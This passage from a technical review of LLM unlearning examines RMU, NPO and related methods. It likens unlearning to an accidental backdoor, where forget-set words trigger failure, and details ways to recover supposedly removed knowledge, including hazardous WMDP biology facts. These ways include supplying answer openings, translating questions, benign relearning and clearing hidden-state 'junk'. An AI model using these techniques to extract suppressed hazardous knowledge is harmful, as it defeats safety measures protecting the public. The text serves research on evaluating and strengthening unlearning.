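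Their perplexity scores do include the original model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, in this case to the original model. On WMDP, pairing the questions raised the perplexity of the original model's answers from 1.4 to 2.1 and that of the NPO model's answers from 101 to 274. The increase was larger for the NPO model, but its answers were already very unpredictable when the harmless question was asked alone. NPO's steady performance on the altered test therefore doesn't mean that the model was undamaged. Pairing doesn't always raise perplexity. On the celebrity benchmark, it lowered the perplexity of the gradient ascent model's answers from 3.6 to 2.6.

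Neither experiment with pairs isolates the effect of keywords, because a whole forget question also includes a topic, a style and often several names. The altered examination is better evidence of whether single words act as a trigger.

### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang, Hoang and colleagues explain the weakness by comparing unlearning with a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a trigger, such as an unusual word, to some training examples and gives them all the same wrong label. The model learns to answer inputs without the trigger normally and to produce the wrong label whenever the trigger appears.

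RMU training resembles a backdoor attack, but without an attacker. The forget-set texts correspond to the poisoned examples, the forget-tokens to the trigger, and RMU's random target vector to the wrong label. The retain set corresponds to the clean examples, but it rarely contains forget-tokens, so training does little to preserve the model's normal behavior when one appears in an algebra question.

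Comparing RMU to a backdoor explains why it can leave MMLU accuracy almost unchanged and still produce a model that fails when a question contains one word from the forget set. A successful backdoor is meant to have no visible effect on inputs without the trigger.

The comparison with backdoors is less exact in one respect, because forget texts differ from retain texts in many ways at once, while a poisoned example usually differs from ordinary text only in its trigger. On WMDP, for instance, the model could learn to react to scientific prose as well as to particular terms. Under the backdoor account, unlearning installs a conditional failure. Showing that single tokens are the condition takes further evidence, and the altered examination provides some for RMU.

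It explains much less about NPO, which has no fixed vector to serve as the wrong label. Dang, Hoang and colleagues argue that NPO also amounts to randomising hidden states, so we would expect it to be similarly fragile. Hu and colleagues' results are evidence against a strong version of that claim, unless the missing comparison with the original model would show considerable damage.

### Does a forget-token act like random noise?

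Dang, Hoang and colleagues support their remedy with a theorem. It assumes that a forget-token in a harmless question adds small random noise, with a mean of zero, to the model's hidden states. Under that assumption, adding noise during unlearning makes the model more likely to withstand the disturbance when it answers the question.

For RMU, the assumption is doubtful. RMU's random direction u never changes during training, so if a forget-token moves a hidden state z part of the way to the target, the shift m tends to point the same way each time. Its effect on the loss is approximately

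$$\ell(z+m) - \ell(z) \approx \nabla \ell(z)\cdot m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m^{\top} H m$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. If m were noise with zero mean, the first term would average out to zero over many draws. With a fixed direction it doesn't, and a shift that consistently raises the loss will do so in every question.

The size of the noise also matters. A hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 components. If noise is equally strong in all of them, its typical component along any one direction is 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its total length. The noise would therefore have to be large, with a total length of about 416, to typically reach the target vector's length of 6.5 along u. A forget-token in a harmless question may cause a much smaller shift along u, but noise would still have to be about 64 times as long as that shift to typically match it.

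The randomness of u does not justify the assumption for a released model, which has a single u. The shift would have a mean close to zero if averaged over many possible training runs, but a developer releases the model from only one run.

Research on RMU's internals also suggests that it pushes hidden states in a consistent direction. In earlier work on why RMU produces nonsense, Dang, Pham and colleagues examined how the length of the target vector affects how closely the hidden states of forget text align with the random direction. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes RMU as flooding the model's hidden states with "junk" when the text is hazardous. A simple intervention cleared most of the junk and mostly restored the model's coherence, which would be harder if the junk pointed in a new direction at every token.

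However, this evidence comes from forget texts, and the theorem is about harmless questions that contain a forget-token. One could test the theorem's assumption directly by inserting many different forget-tokens into many harmless questions and averaging the shifts they cause. The assumption requires this average to be near zero. If it pointed along u, the theorem wouldn't apply to RMU, though the remedy might still work in practice.

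### Random Noise Augmentation

The remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), adds small random noise to the hidden states for retain-set text during unlearning. Dang, Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a defence against the backdoor. They report that RNA makes unlearned models significantly more robust and preserves performance on both forget and retain questions. Developers can use it with different models and unlearning methods.

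The preserved forgetting scores are good for a developer, but they don't show what happened to the trigger. RNA may have removed it, in which case the model must fail the forget questions for some other reason, and the obvious candidate is that it no longer has the knowledge. Or RNA may have narrowed the trigger, so that one forget-token in an algebra question no longer sets it off but four or five in a biology question still do.

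The narrower trigger seems more likely for RMU. Clearing the junk from an RMU model's hidden states brought back a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all of it, so the junk caused much of the failure. If RNA stopped forget-tokens from producing junk altogether, accuracy on the forget questions should rise substantially, and it apparently doesn't. Even with RNA, the forget loss still trains the model to send forget texts to the random target, which is how the trigger was created. This argument is indirect, because RNA acts during unlearning and might lead the model to a different solution from the one ordinary RMU finds.

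Hu and colleagues' benchmark allows changes to more than one wrong option, so comparing questions with one, two and three forget-tokens would help to decide the matter. If an RNA model stayed accurate with one forget-token but failed with three, the trigger would still be there with a higher threshold. Steady accuracy across all three conditions would be better evidence of removal, but the model might still react only to forget-tokens in sentences about biology. A researcher would then have to clear the junk from the RNA model and see whether the forgotten answers return.

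A narrower trigger is still useful, because someone who asks a chemistry question that happens to mention a virus needs a usable answer, whatever the weights still contain. But a developer who wants to remove knowledge should be wary of counting better retain-robustness as progress, because a more precise trigger makes suppression harder to notice.

### What would count against the keyword account

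The comparison between RMU and the original model on the altered examination shows that unlearning caused the damage, but not that the damage depends on words from the forget set. "SARS-CoV-2" is also out of place among the answers to an algebra question, and unlearning might have made the model fragile to any out-of-place term. Neither Thaker and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report results for terms from an unrelated field, such as the name of a mineral or a medieval treaty. If those terms did equal damage, the keyword account would be wrong about the cause.

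A second comparison would use words that belong to the topic but never occurred in the forget set. A developer could unlearn Harry Potter with texts that never mention Hufflepuff, then put "Hufflepuff" and "Gryffindor" into otherwise identical arithmetic problems. If only "Gryffindor" made the answers worse, the trigger would be words from the forget set. If both made them equally worse, the trigger would be the whole topic, including any word the model associates with the wizarding world.

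The damage should also grow with the number of times a term appeared in the forget set, though the gap between the 28-point and 11-point losses is only weak evidence of this.

The position of the forget-token offers another check. These models process text from left to right, so a forget-token can disturb only its own hidden state and those of later tokens. In a question about Euler's theorem, a forget-token in option A can distort how the model processes the other three options, while one in option D cannot affect the question or the first three options. If a forget-token damages whatever follows it, accuracy should tend to fall further when the altered option comes first. Both research groups randomly chose which wrong option to alter, so sorting their existing results by position would test this.

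## Facts that survive in another wording, sentence pattern or language

A word from the forget set can make an RMU model answer a harmless question badly. The opposite experiment is to ask for the same forgotten fact in different ways. If the model answers correctly for some wordings, the wordings it fails on indicate what unlearning has suppressed.

### One fact in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, used 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, as targets for unlearning. The names come from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts that models learn in their original training, so the facts are less artificial than TOFU's. They asked about each person in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question answered with a letter, and a direct question whose answer the model must spell out character by character.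 Spelling out "1947" takes different tokens from writing it normally. The score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its value before unlearning. Rejection tuning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from which NPO derives, train on questions and answers. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO teaches it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary prose about the person. The last row is concept redirection, Ye and colleagues' method.

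| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.47 | 48.95 | 20.03 | 14.62 |
| NPO | 46.81 | 53.37 | 19.63 | 17.33 |
| Rejection tuning | 58.12 | 34.03 | 5.67 | 19.23 |
| DPO | 48.89 | 27.32 | 4.45 | 11.63 |
| Concept redirection | 71.47 | 59.62 | 24.50 | 28.72 |

Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. Rejection tuning and DPO show cross-task transfer failure. They work best on direct questions, which resemble their training data, and lose most of their effect on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent and NPO show unseen token generalization failure. They work about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the answer consists of tokens that training never made improbable. For example, training may have lowered the probability of "1947" in text about King, but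 it did not lower the probability of the letter "A", which can stand for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

The multiple-choice results somewhat exaggerate the failure to unlearn, because a model can guess correctly. If the questions have four options, even a model with no knowledge of the facts would give the right letter a probability of about 25%. NPO lowered the probability of the right letter from 71.48% to 57.45%, which is 30% of the way to 25% but still well short of its 53% reduction on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts.

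General damage to a model can also look like forgetting. In Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.51% for facts it was meant to remove and by 71.56% for facts the model was supposed to keep.

These results are hard to explain with a simple keyword account. Questions about King normally name him in all four formats, so a model that had learned to fail whenever his name appeared should do about equally badly in each. Gradient ascent and NPO seem to have suppressed certain words as outputs while leaving the model able to use the fact in other ways.

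Concept redirection depends on the name. It alters one weight matrix so that the hidden state for "Stephen King" becomes, for example, the one for "Donald Trump", and the model answers with facts about Trump. It had the largest effect in every format on Llama 3, and no score on retained facts fell by more than 7.82%. But the method is designed to redirect the name rather than erase the facts about King, so a question that described him without naming him might well get around it. A model must therefore fail in every format if the facts have been removed, but it can also do so if they are only suppressed.

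### How probability moves to a paraphrase

A model can also keep an answer but word it differently. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, in which a model with 1 billion parameters had learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." The usual scores would count this as a success, because the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20.

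Li and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering one must raise others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the first answer below and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The trained answer, which mentions English | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| "She mainly writes in English" | 0.06 | 0.564 |
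| An answer that mentions Chinese | 0.01 | 0.094 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | 0.282 |

The probabilities in the last three rows used to total 0.10 and now total 0.94, so each has grown by a factor of 9.4. The model now rarely gives the trained answer, but the probability that it mentions English has fallen only from 0.96 to 0.62.

Gradient ascent makes the shift more lopsided than this. If y is the unwanted answer and j any other, the softmax function gives

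$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

A step of size η that lowers log p_y therefore raises the logit z_j of each alternative j by ηp_j. If two alternatives have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of about e^(0.05η). In a model that knows the fact, the most likely alternatives are mostly restatements of it. Real models apply the softmax one token at a time, but the same shift occurs at each token.

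To test the explanation, Li and colleagues generated answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model judged the most probable fifth to be closest in meaning to the original answers. The NPO model's replies were nearly as close as that top fifth, and considerably closer than the retrained model's. Lucky guesses can't explain the difference, since the retrained model could make them too. The probable paraphrases also kept their probability throughout NPO training, whereas under gradient ascent their probability first rose and then collapsed along with the rest of the model.

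Their remedy adds the model's own most confident answers to the forget set. When the same small model was trained to forget 20 authors, the remedy scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. On WMDP, both methods brought biology accuracy close to chance, but MMLU accuracy was 54% with the remedy and 44% with NPO. The remedy suppresses more wordings, but it may still miss the letters and spelled-out answers that Ye and colleagues tested.

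### Restoring names through a sentence pattern

If unlearning suppresses a form of expression, further training on that form should bring the facts back, even if the new texts are about other people. To test this, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten authors from the TOFU benchmark with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The target questions were about an author's full name, such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956 (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti).

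They then trained the unlearned model further on one of two sets of questions and answers. The first covered other facts about the same authors, such as where Basil was born. The second asked for full names in the same sentence pattern as the target questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember. They measured the resemblance between two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

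where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the same-author set and 0.45 for the same-pattern set.

Training on the same-pattern set restored more names under all three unlearning methods. In one series of measurements, the model gave 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps of further training, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. Training on other facts about the same authors restored none. There were only about ten target authors, so each name accounts for about ten percentage points, but the gap is far too large to come from one or two names.

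Yoon and colleagues also gave the retrained model both kinds of further training, and it never produced a target name. Neither training set teaches a model to answer the target questions, so the names the unlearned model produced must have come from what it still held, which is direct evidence of suppression.

The evidence that sentence pattern is the cause is weaker. The same-pattern set also trains the model to produce a name from a description, which the same-author set does not. The similarity measure is also crude. When Yoon and colleagues reanalysed an earlier relearning benchmark, meaningless Latin filler scored 0.18 for similarity to questions about Harry Potter, so 0.23 may be little more than the score of unrelated text. Once every set had the same number of training steps, the filler also restored Harry Potter answers about as well as passages about Harry did. That result counts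 against topic as the main cause, but a shared English sentence pattern can't explain it either.

One experiment made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten questions about Harry Potter, nearly all of the form "What is ...?". Training the model afterwards on prose about Harry had little effect on its scores, even though the prose answered five of the questions. Training on similar questions about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and others had a strong effect and sometimes raised the scores above their level before unlearning. Since the original model had forgotten nothing, part of that gain must come from learning to answer short questions well.

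In the other experiment, the forget text was a biomedical review article. One training set repeated the article's sentences with key terms replaced by irrelevant ones, such as "caravans" and "stalactites", and another imitated the test questions. Training on the altered sentences restored nearly all the lost performance after about 24 steps. Training on the imitation questions restored much less, so practice at answering questions can't fully explain the recovery. But some of the altered sentences kept the abbreviated name of the enzyme the article discusses, so keywords may have contributed.

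### Supplying the start of the answer

Yoon and colleagues also recovered names without any further training. They gave the unlearned model a target question and the start of its answer, from "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" through the word "is". The model supplied the right name in about 90% of cases, throughout the range of unlearning steps they tested.

This can happen because lowering the probability of the opening is enough to make the whole answer improbable. The target answers have similar openings but different names, so an unlearning update on any one of them makes the shared opening less likely, while each name is made less likely only by its own examples. Yoon and colleagues found that the ratio of average loss on the shared template to average loss on the names rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the template lost proportionally more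 probability.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured the reverse for NPO with a retain loss. Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss to protect the template, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because SCRUB trains on the retain set and was still especially vulnerable to the same-pattern questions.

Keywords alone don't easily explain these results. The target question doesn't contain the author's name, so the name can't be what makes the model fail. The distinctive words in the prompt are the place and date of birth, and the supplied opening repeats them. If those words triggered the failure, repeating them should make it worse. Instead, the model, which could no longer start the sentence itself, finishes it correctly when given the opening.

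### Short answers in TOFU and whole topics in WMDP

The keyword findings on WMDP and the template findings on TOFU can both be right if training tends to suppress whatever the forget texts have most in common. Yoon and colleagues' target answers share a sentence pattern but contain different names. WMDP's biology texts are long articles with varied sentences, and they share a vocabulary that is rare in the retain set.

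Most of the evidence for keyword triggers concerns RMU, which can disrupt the model while it is still processing the question. The template evidence comes from different methods, which lower the probability of an answer. A model unlearned with one of these may process the question normally and fail only when it begins to answer.

Because the benchmark and the method changed together, the difference can't be attributed entirely to either one. Running RMU on TOFU and then supplying the answer's opening would help separate their effects. If RMU reacts to words in the question, the opening should help much less than it did after gradient ascent.

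### Unlearning with varied paraphrases

Yoon and colleagues' remedy is syntactic diversification, which breaks up the common pattern before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in different styles while keeping the answers the same, then removed rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget set and the same-pattern training questions from 0.45 to 0.22.

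After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, further training with the same-pattern set brought back none of the names. Supplying the opening of the answer recovered 30% of them at step 25 and none later. The loss on the template and the loss on the names also became about equal. Forgetting took fewer steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge:

| Utility (average of three scores) | Original questions | Varied questions |
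|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.401 | 0.485 |
| World facts | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| Retained TOFU authors | 0.161 | 0.313 |

Paraphrases written by Llama 3 8B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. Paraphrasing probably helps more when the forget set is repetitive, since rewording the WMDP articles, which already vary, made little difference to the scores.

The improvement is real, but it does not show that the knowledge was removed. Even with varied questions, the average probability of the right answers about retained authors was only 0.06. A model this damaged may fail to produce the forgotten names because it now answers TOFU questions badly in general. The further training also used the old sentence pattern, which no longer resembled the questions in the forget set. A harder test would ask for other authors' names in the new patterns and check whether the forgotten names return.

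### Other languages and scripts

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps its meaning. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translations of TOFU to make a model unlearn 20 authors in one language, then tested it in others. Their method, UNLEARN, identifies the part of the weights that represents the facts and subtracts it. The table gives Llama 3's forget quality, which is the p-value from comparing it with a retrained model. Lizzo and Heck count a value above 0.1 as success. Before unlearning, every value was below 10⁻¹¹.

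| Language of the test | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi (native script) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.00165 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.0896 |
| Hindi in native script | 0.0396 | 0.154 |

Unlearning in English passed the test in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi and narrowly failed in native-script Hindi, though a p-value doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. The result was clearer for unlearning in native-script Hindi, which failed the test in every other version, by a wide margin in English, Spanish and Italian. Lizzo and Heck also found that removing the part of the weights shared by the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. They acknowledge that they tested only one unlearning method and used invented facts.

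Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested RMU and two other methods across 174 combinations of language and script. One was SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and the other was gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss. Their models learned and unlearned the facts in one language. They calculated how much of the knowledge remained as

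$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}$$

where p is the average probability of the right answers. Removal is then 1 − R, so 100% means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one:

| Method | Original language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |
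| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |

Translating the question alone left most of the unlearning in place. Much more knowledge survived SimNPO and RMU when the answer was also in another language, which resembles Ye and colleagues' finding that suppression weakens when the answer uses new tokens. However, the last column is the least reliable, because learning the facts had raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the original. That left little to remove, so small changes produce large percentages. The 110.5% figure means that gradient difference pushed the probability of the right answer below the retrained model's level.

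Averages also hide the worst cases. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using romanised Hindi questions, the probability of the right answer about one author's genre fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. They conclude that the methods suppress syntactic routes and leave the meaning intact. But the two questions have the same words and grammar and differ only in script, which changes the tokens, including those of the author's name. This example is therefore better evidence that particular tokens trigger the suppression than that sentence patterns do.

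Wording made a difference within English too. After unlearning, the model assigned one author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me", and 0.621 when it began "What is" and put the date of birth before the place of birth.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Someone may be able to recover a forgotten fact without asking for it directly if the model can still infer it from other facts. In their Harry Potter experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to break such chains of inference without unlearning every fact in them. For example, the model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's, so unlearning either fact breaks the chain. Their algorithm finds a minimum cut, the set of supporting facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every known chain.

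With NPO and a retain loss, unlearning only the target facts gave Qwen3.5-27B a score of 0.555 out of 1 for how far the chains had weakened. Also unlearning every supporting fact found raised the score to 0.947, while adding only the minimum cut raised it to 0.883. Using the smaller set made more difference for Gemma4-31B. Unlearning all the supporting facts brought its score to 0.999, but the model then gave its old answers to only 19.6% of questions about nearby facts. With the minimum cut, its score was 0.583 and it gave its old answers to 84.4% of those questions. Coverage also became harder as the number of targets grew. Qwen's average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

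These scores measure the model's confidence in the supporting facts, not whether it inferred that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Some recovery of this kind would also be acceptable under the retraining standard, because a model trained without any statement that the two are siblings could still infer it from texts about their parents. Even so, the fact hasn't been removed, because it can be obtained from the model's outputs. To prevent the inference, a developer has to unlearn true statements that nobody asked to remove.

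### Related texts as a stress test

A model that has unlearned a novel might also still be able to write about its characters and world in sentences the novel doesn't contain. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Erasure Illusion* with a fantasy novel published after Llama-3-8B's pretraining cutoff. They fine-tuned the model on a collection that included the novel, then used NPO to unlearn the novel, and applied Min-K% Prob, the statistic behind MUSE's privacy score, to fan fiction based on it. Fan-fiction sentences appeared less unlearned the further they were from the novel's sentences, as measured by the model's hidden states.

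Fan fiction exists for few forget sets, so Jia and colleagues generate related sentences automatically. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set and use it to rewrite forget-set sentences repeatedly, steering each rewrite away from the hidden states of the originals. They keep a sentence only if it reads fluently, it is far enough from the forget set, and fine-tuning made it more probable. The last condition is meant to ensure that the sentence expresses something a model can learn from the forget set.

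Jia and colleagues then used NPO and RMU to unlearn three forget sets from each of three models, which gave 18 unlearned models, and scored each on the original and the related sentences with seven common measures. In 61.1% of cases, the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, which they counted as inconsistent. In most comparisons, the related sentences appeared less thoroughly unlearned.

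The 61.1% measures how often a deliberately difficult test exposes a gap, not how much knowledge typically survives. The procedure selects sentences far from the forget set, where Jia and colleagues expected the measures to fail. Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, because Min-K% Prob estimates whether a particular passage was in the training data and need not give a novel and its fan fiction similar scores. Jia and colleagues left out comparisons with a retrained model because retraining is too expensive in practice. Without that comparison, a high score on a related sentence could reflect either surviving knowledge of the novel or the model's general familiarity with fantasy fiction.

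## What mode connectivity shows about an unlearned model

Paraphrases and translations test a model's answers. Pal and colleagues also compared the weights of unlearned models, using a property called mode connectivity. They took the result as evidence that unlearning with a small part of the forget set works as well as unlearning with all of it.

### Basins, barriers and averaged weights

A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space with seven billion dimensions. The loss at each point measures how badly a model with those weights does on some set of texts. A loss landscape represents this loss as the height of the ground. A basin is a low region with no high ground inside it, and a barrier is the high ground between two basins. Training moves a model downhill into a basin.

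Two trained models are mode-connected if some path between them stays low. Linear mode connectivity is stricter, because the path must be a straight line. If the models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the points on the line are

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two models' weights. The researcher simply computes these averages, without any training, and tests the resulting model. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give the usual definition of a barrier's height, where L is the loss:

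$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big[L(\theta(\alpha)) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

This is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends.

A higher UE means better unlearning, so a barrier appears as a dip on a plot of UE. Suppose two unlearned models each have a UE of 70. If the model halfway between them has a UE of 69, the dip is one point and the models count as connected. If the halfway model has a UE of 40, the dip is 30 points and the models are in separate basins. In the second case, the halfway model gets 60% of the questions right, almost as many as Zephyr did on biology before unlearning. Averaging weights doesn't add knowledge of biology, so the two unlearned models must still have held it.

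Such a dip could occur because averaging halves each model's change. If unlearning added Δ₁ to the original weights θ₀ in one run and Δ₂ in the other, the midpoint is

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2$$

If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are nearly the same, the midpoint contains almost the whole change. If they are unrelated, it contains half of each, which may not be enough to make the model fail. A flat line therefore suggests that the two runs changed the weights in similar ways, or that half of either change is enough.

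### The line between two unlearned models

Pal and colleagues measured UE along the line between a model unlearned with a random subset of the forget set (a coreset) and one unlearned with the full set, using RMU and NPO on both biology and cybersecurity. UE was nearly constant when the coreset contained 5% or 10% of the documents, and roughly constant at 1%. They conclude that the two models are in the same basin, and that this supports the coreset-unlearned model's faithfulness to the model unlearned with the full set, rather than to a retrained model.

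However, UE is not enough on its own, because a model that has stopped working also scores about 75. Averaging could therefore ruin the model without producing a dip. If the midpoint had a UE of 74 and an MMLU accuracy of 25%, the UE plot would look almost flat even though the model had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Plotting MMLU accuracy along the same line would show whether this had happened.

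The models at the two ends of a flat line can also differ in how well their unlearning withstands later fine-tuning, since some models unlearned with small subsets regain the knowledge faster.

### Why a flat line was likely in advance

Both models in each comparison began as the same copy of Zephyr. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a shared pretrained starting point is the most important condition for strong connectivity between language models. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) attributes this to fine-tuned models sharing a long training history and differing only in the last update, but adds that a shared history doesn't guarantee a low-loss path between them.

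*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) compares training to two hikers descending a mountain in fog. If they separate near the top, they may end up on opposite sides of the mountain, but if they separate lower down, they will probably reach the same valley. To test this, Singh and colleagues copied an image classifier at different stages of training and trained the copies on the same images in different orders. Copies made before any training ended up separated by a wide ridge of high loss, while the loss rose only slightly between copies made after 15 passes through the data.

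They also derive an approximation for the height of the barrier. If the loss has a similar curvature around both models, given by a matrix H of second derivatives, then at the midpoint

$$\text{barrier} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,(\theta_2-\theta_1)^{\top} H\,(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

Halving the distance between the models cuts the barrier to a quarter of its height. Unlearned models share all of their pretraining and diverge only during the short unlearning runs that follow. RMU changes weights in only three layers. In Pal and colleagues' comparison, the coreset documents are also part of the full forget set, so the two runs share some of their data.

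The approximation assumes that both models are at a minimum of the loss, but developers stop unlearning early. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) found that the forget-set loss is very sharp around a model unlearned with NPO, so small changes to the weights can change that loss a lot. A flat line was therefore likely for NPO, but not guaranteed.

### What a barrier would have meant

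Juneja and colleagues show that a shared starting point does not always produce a flat line. They studied copies of BERT, an older language model, that they and other researchers had fine-tuned from identical weights. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of a small output layer. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some pairs of copies had large barriers between them.

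The barriers separated models that solved the task in different ways. Models in one group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Given "The dog scared the cat", they tended to accept "The dog was scared by the cat", which reuses its words but doesn't follow from it. Models in the other group used syntax. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups on two other tasks, judging whether questions are paraphrases and whether sentences are grammatical, though outliers on the grammar task were very rare.

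This gives Pal and colleagues' test some value. If unlearning with 30 documents had produced a model that reacts to single words, and unlearning with 600 one that reacts to the meaning of a passage, a barrier could well have appeared between them. Pal and colleagues found none, which is some evidence that the two models fail in the same way.

However, the models that relied on word overlap were also well connected to one another, so linear connectivity grouped models by strategy, whether or not the strategy was good. Two unlearned models whose outputs break down at the word "Hogwarts" but that retain all their knowledge of Harry Potter should pass the test as easily as two models that have lost it.

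Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, state the inference more precisely. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They conjecture that models with no linear connection, even after allowing for different arrangements of equivalent neurons, must be mechanistically dissimilar. The converse is weaker because their argument doesn't exclude linear connections between dissimilar models, though they describe such connections as exceptional and mainly theoretical.

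One of their experiments resembles unlearning. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which a small box often gave away the right answer, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. In one case, a model still relied on the box after ordinary fine-tuning with small steps, even though its 75.8% accuracy on pictures without boxes suggested it had learned to look at the objects. Its accuracy was 90.1% when they replaced the object and left the box, but only 17.5% when they put the box in a random place. Models fine-tuned with small or medium steps generally stayed linearly connected to the original. Fine-tuning designed to create a barrier gave 74.1% accuracy without boxes and 73.4% with randomly placed boxes, but only 8.75% when the box was the only informative part of the picture.

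If this carries over to language models, the straight line between the weights of the unlearned model and those of the original would be more informative. If the loss on ordinary text stayed flat along that line, it would suggest that unlearning had left much of the original mechanism in place.

### Curved paths and different training methods

Pal and colleagues tested only straight lines and only on WMDP. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) used TOFU, MUSE, the cybersecurity part of WMDP and three classification tasks. For the language models, they tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. They required that, along a path, the loss on the retain set not rise above the weighted average of its values at the two ends, and that the loss on the forget set not fall below the weighted average of its own end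 values.

Besides straight lines, they tested curves of the form

$$(1-t)^2\,\theta_1 \;+\; t^2\,\theta_2 \;+\; 2t(1-t)\,b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here b is an extra set of weights that bends the path, trained so that the models along the curve have low loss. A low-loss curve is much weaker evidence that two models are similar than a low-loss straight line. Lubana and colleagues argue that, in a large enough network, some low-loss path exists even between models with entirely different mechanisms, and they easily found such curves.

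Training the curve can also do some of the unlearning. Shi and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use this as an unlearning method for image classifiers. They join the original model to a roughly unlearned one and train the bend for low loss on the retain set and high loss on the forget set. Some models along the curve are better unlearned than the roughly unlearned model at its end. A good curve may therefore result from training the bend rather than from any similarity between the models it joins.

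Cheng and Amiri first joined pairs of models unlearned with the same method. Some pairs differed only in random seed. Others also differed in how they were trained. For example, one model might use curriculum learning, which presents examples in a deliberate order, or second-order optimisation, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. The table gives the barriers on forget-set measures, relative to the worse endpoint.

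| Pair of unlearned models | Mean barrier | Largest barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary training | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both curriculum learning | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both second-order optimisation | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with curriculum learning, one without | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One first-order, one second-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Mixed pairs had the largest barriers, and Cheng and Amiri infer that these training methods can lead to different basins. This supports the idea that Pal and colleagues' test could have failed, since changing the training procedure raised the barrier even between models that started from the same weights.

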